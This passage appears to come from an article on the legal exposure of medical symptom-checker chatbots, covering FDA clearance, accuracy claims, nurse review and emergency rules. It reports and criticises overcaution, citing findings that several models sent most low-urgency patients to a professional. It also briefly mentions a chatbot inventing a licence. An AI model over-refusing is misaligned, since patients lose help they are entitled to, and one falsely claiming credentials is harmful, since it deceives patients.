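A hospital in Texas buys a symptom checker from a start-up, which built it on Claude. Patients type in their symptoms and learn whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to the emergency department. Neither the hospital nor the start-up wants the tool to pose as a doctor, but the tool may raise more legal problems than Character.AI's role-play platform.

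The tool's whole purpose is to interpret symptoms for triage, and its users are patients, so the exemption for software that advises professionals doesn't apply. The hospital should ask the start-up whether the FDA has cleared the product and, if not, why the start-up thinks it doesn't need clearance. A reply that the FDA hasn't objected would be a bad sign.

If a start-up advertises that its chatbot is 95% accurate, a hospital should ask who typed in the symptoms during testing. Models have done much better with researchers' complete case descriptions than with what real people remember to mention. The hospital also needs to know how many of the remaining 5% were patients sent home when they should have gone to the emergency department. If the hospital repeats the figure on its own website, an attorney general could treat it as the hospital's claim. Lawyers at McDermott also warn in Law360's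 *State AI Safety Laws Raise New Liabilities For Healthcare Cos* that using third-party AI tools can bring new compliance duties and consumer-protection liability.

The contract with Anthropic is a more immediate problem because it requires a qualified person to review each triage recommendation before the patient receives it. The tool therefore can't answer patients by itself overnight. The hospital could have the chatbot collect the symptoms and draft a recommendation for a nurse to approve. This might also improve the hospital's position with the FDA and the medical board, although the chatbot would still be questioning patients directly.

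Nobody with crushing chest pain should have to wait for a nurse to approve a message. Anthropic's policy exempts fixed rules that require no judgement by the model, so the hospital could write a rule under which certain answers immediately trigger an instruction to call an ambulance. Its clinicians would choose the symptoms and wording in advance. The rule would send some people to hospital unnecessarily, but that is a reasonable trade-off for this symptom.

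### The cost of refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses every medical question might carry the least legal risk for a company. Troutman Pepper Locke's advice that tools should not "function as" clinicians could push companies toward such refusals, because explaining what someone's symptoms might mean is part of a clinician's job. None of the three firms' articles discusses what patients lose if a chatbot stops explaining symptoms.

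The models that Reis and colleagues tested were already cautious. The researchers rated 77 of their 227 patient questions as low urgency, meaning that self-care or a delayed visit would do, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still told most of those patients to see a professional. A visit takes the patient's money and time, and some people use chatbots for health because they can't easily see a professional. If nearly every answer ends by recommending a doctor, people may also stop noticing the recommendation.

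Companies have a weak incentive to fix needless refusals. A dangerous answer leaves a transcript that a lawyer can attach to a complaint, while a person who gets no useful answer usually closes the app. Companies will therefore tend to underestimate the harm of refusing unless they measure it. They could have clinicians review a sample of answers for needless refusals and referrals as well as for false reassurance, and report the two rates together whenever they change the model.

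A chatbot could do much better for the woman in Baltimore, who described two months of low mood, than refuse to answer or pose as a psychiatrist. It could tell her that it is software with no licence, that symptoms like hers can be signs of depression, and that a doctor or a low-cost clinic could assess her. It could ask whether she has thought about harming herself and give her a crisis line if she has. It could explain what sertraline is and that it may take several weeks to work, without suggesting a starting dose. A strict board might still consider part of that answer medical advice under a definition as broad as Maryland's, but the case would be far less attractive to bring than one about an invented licence.
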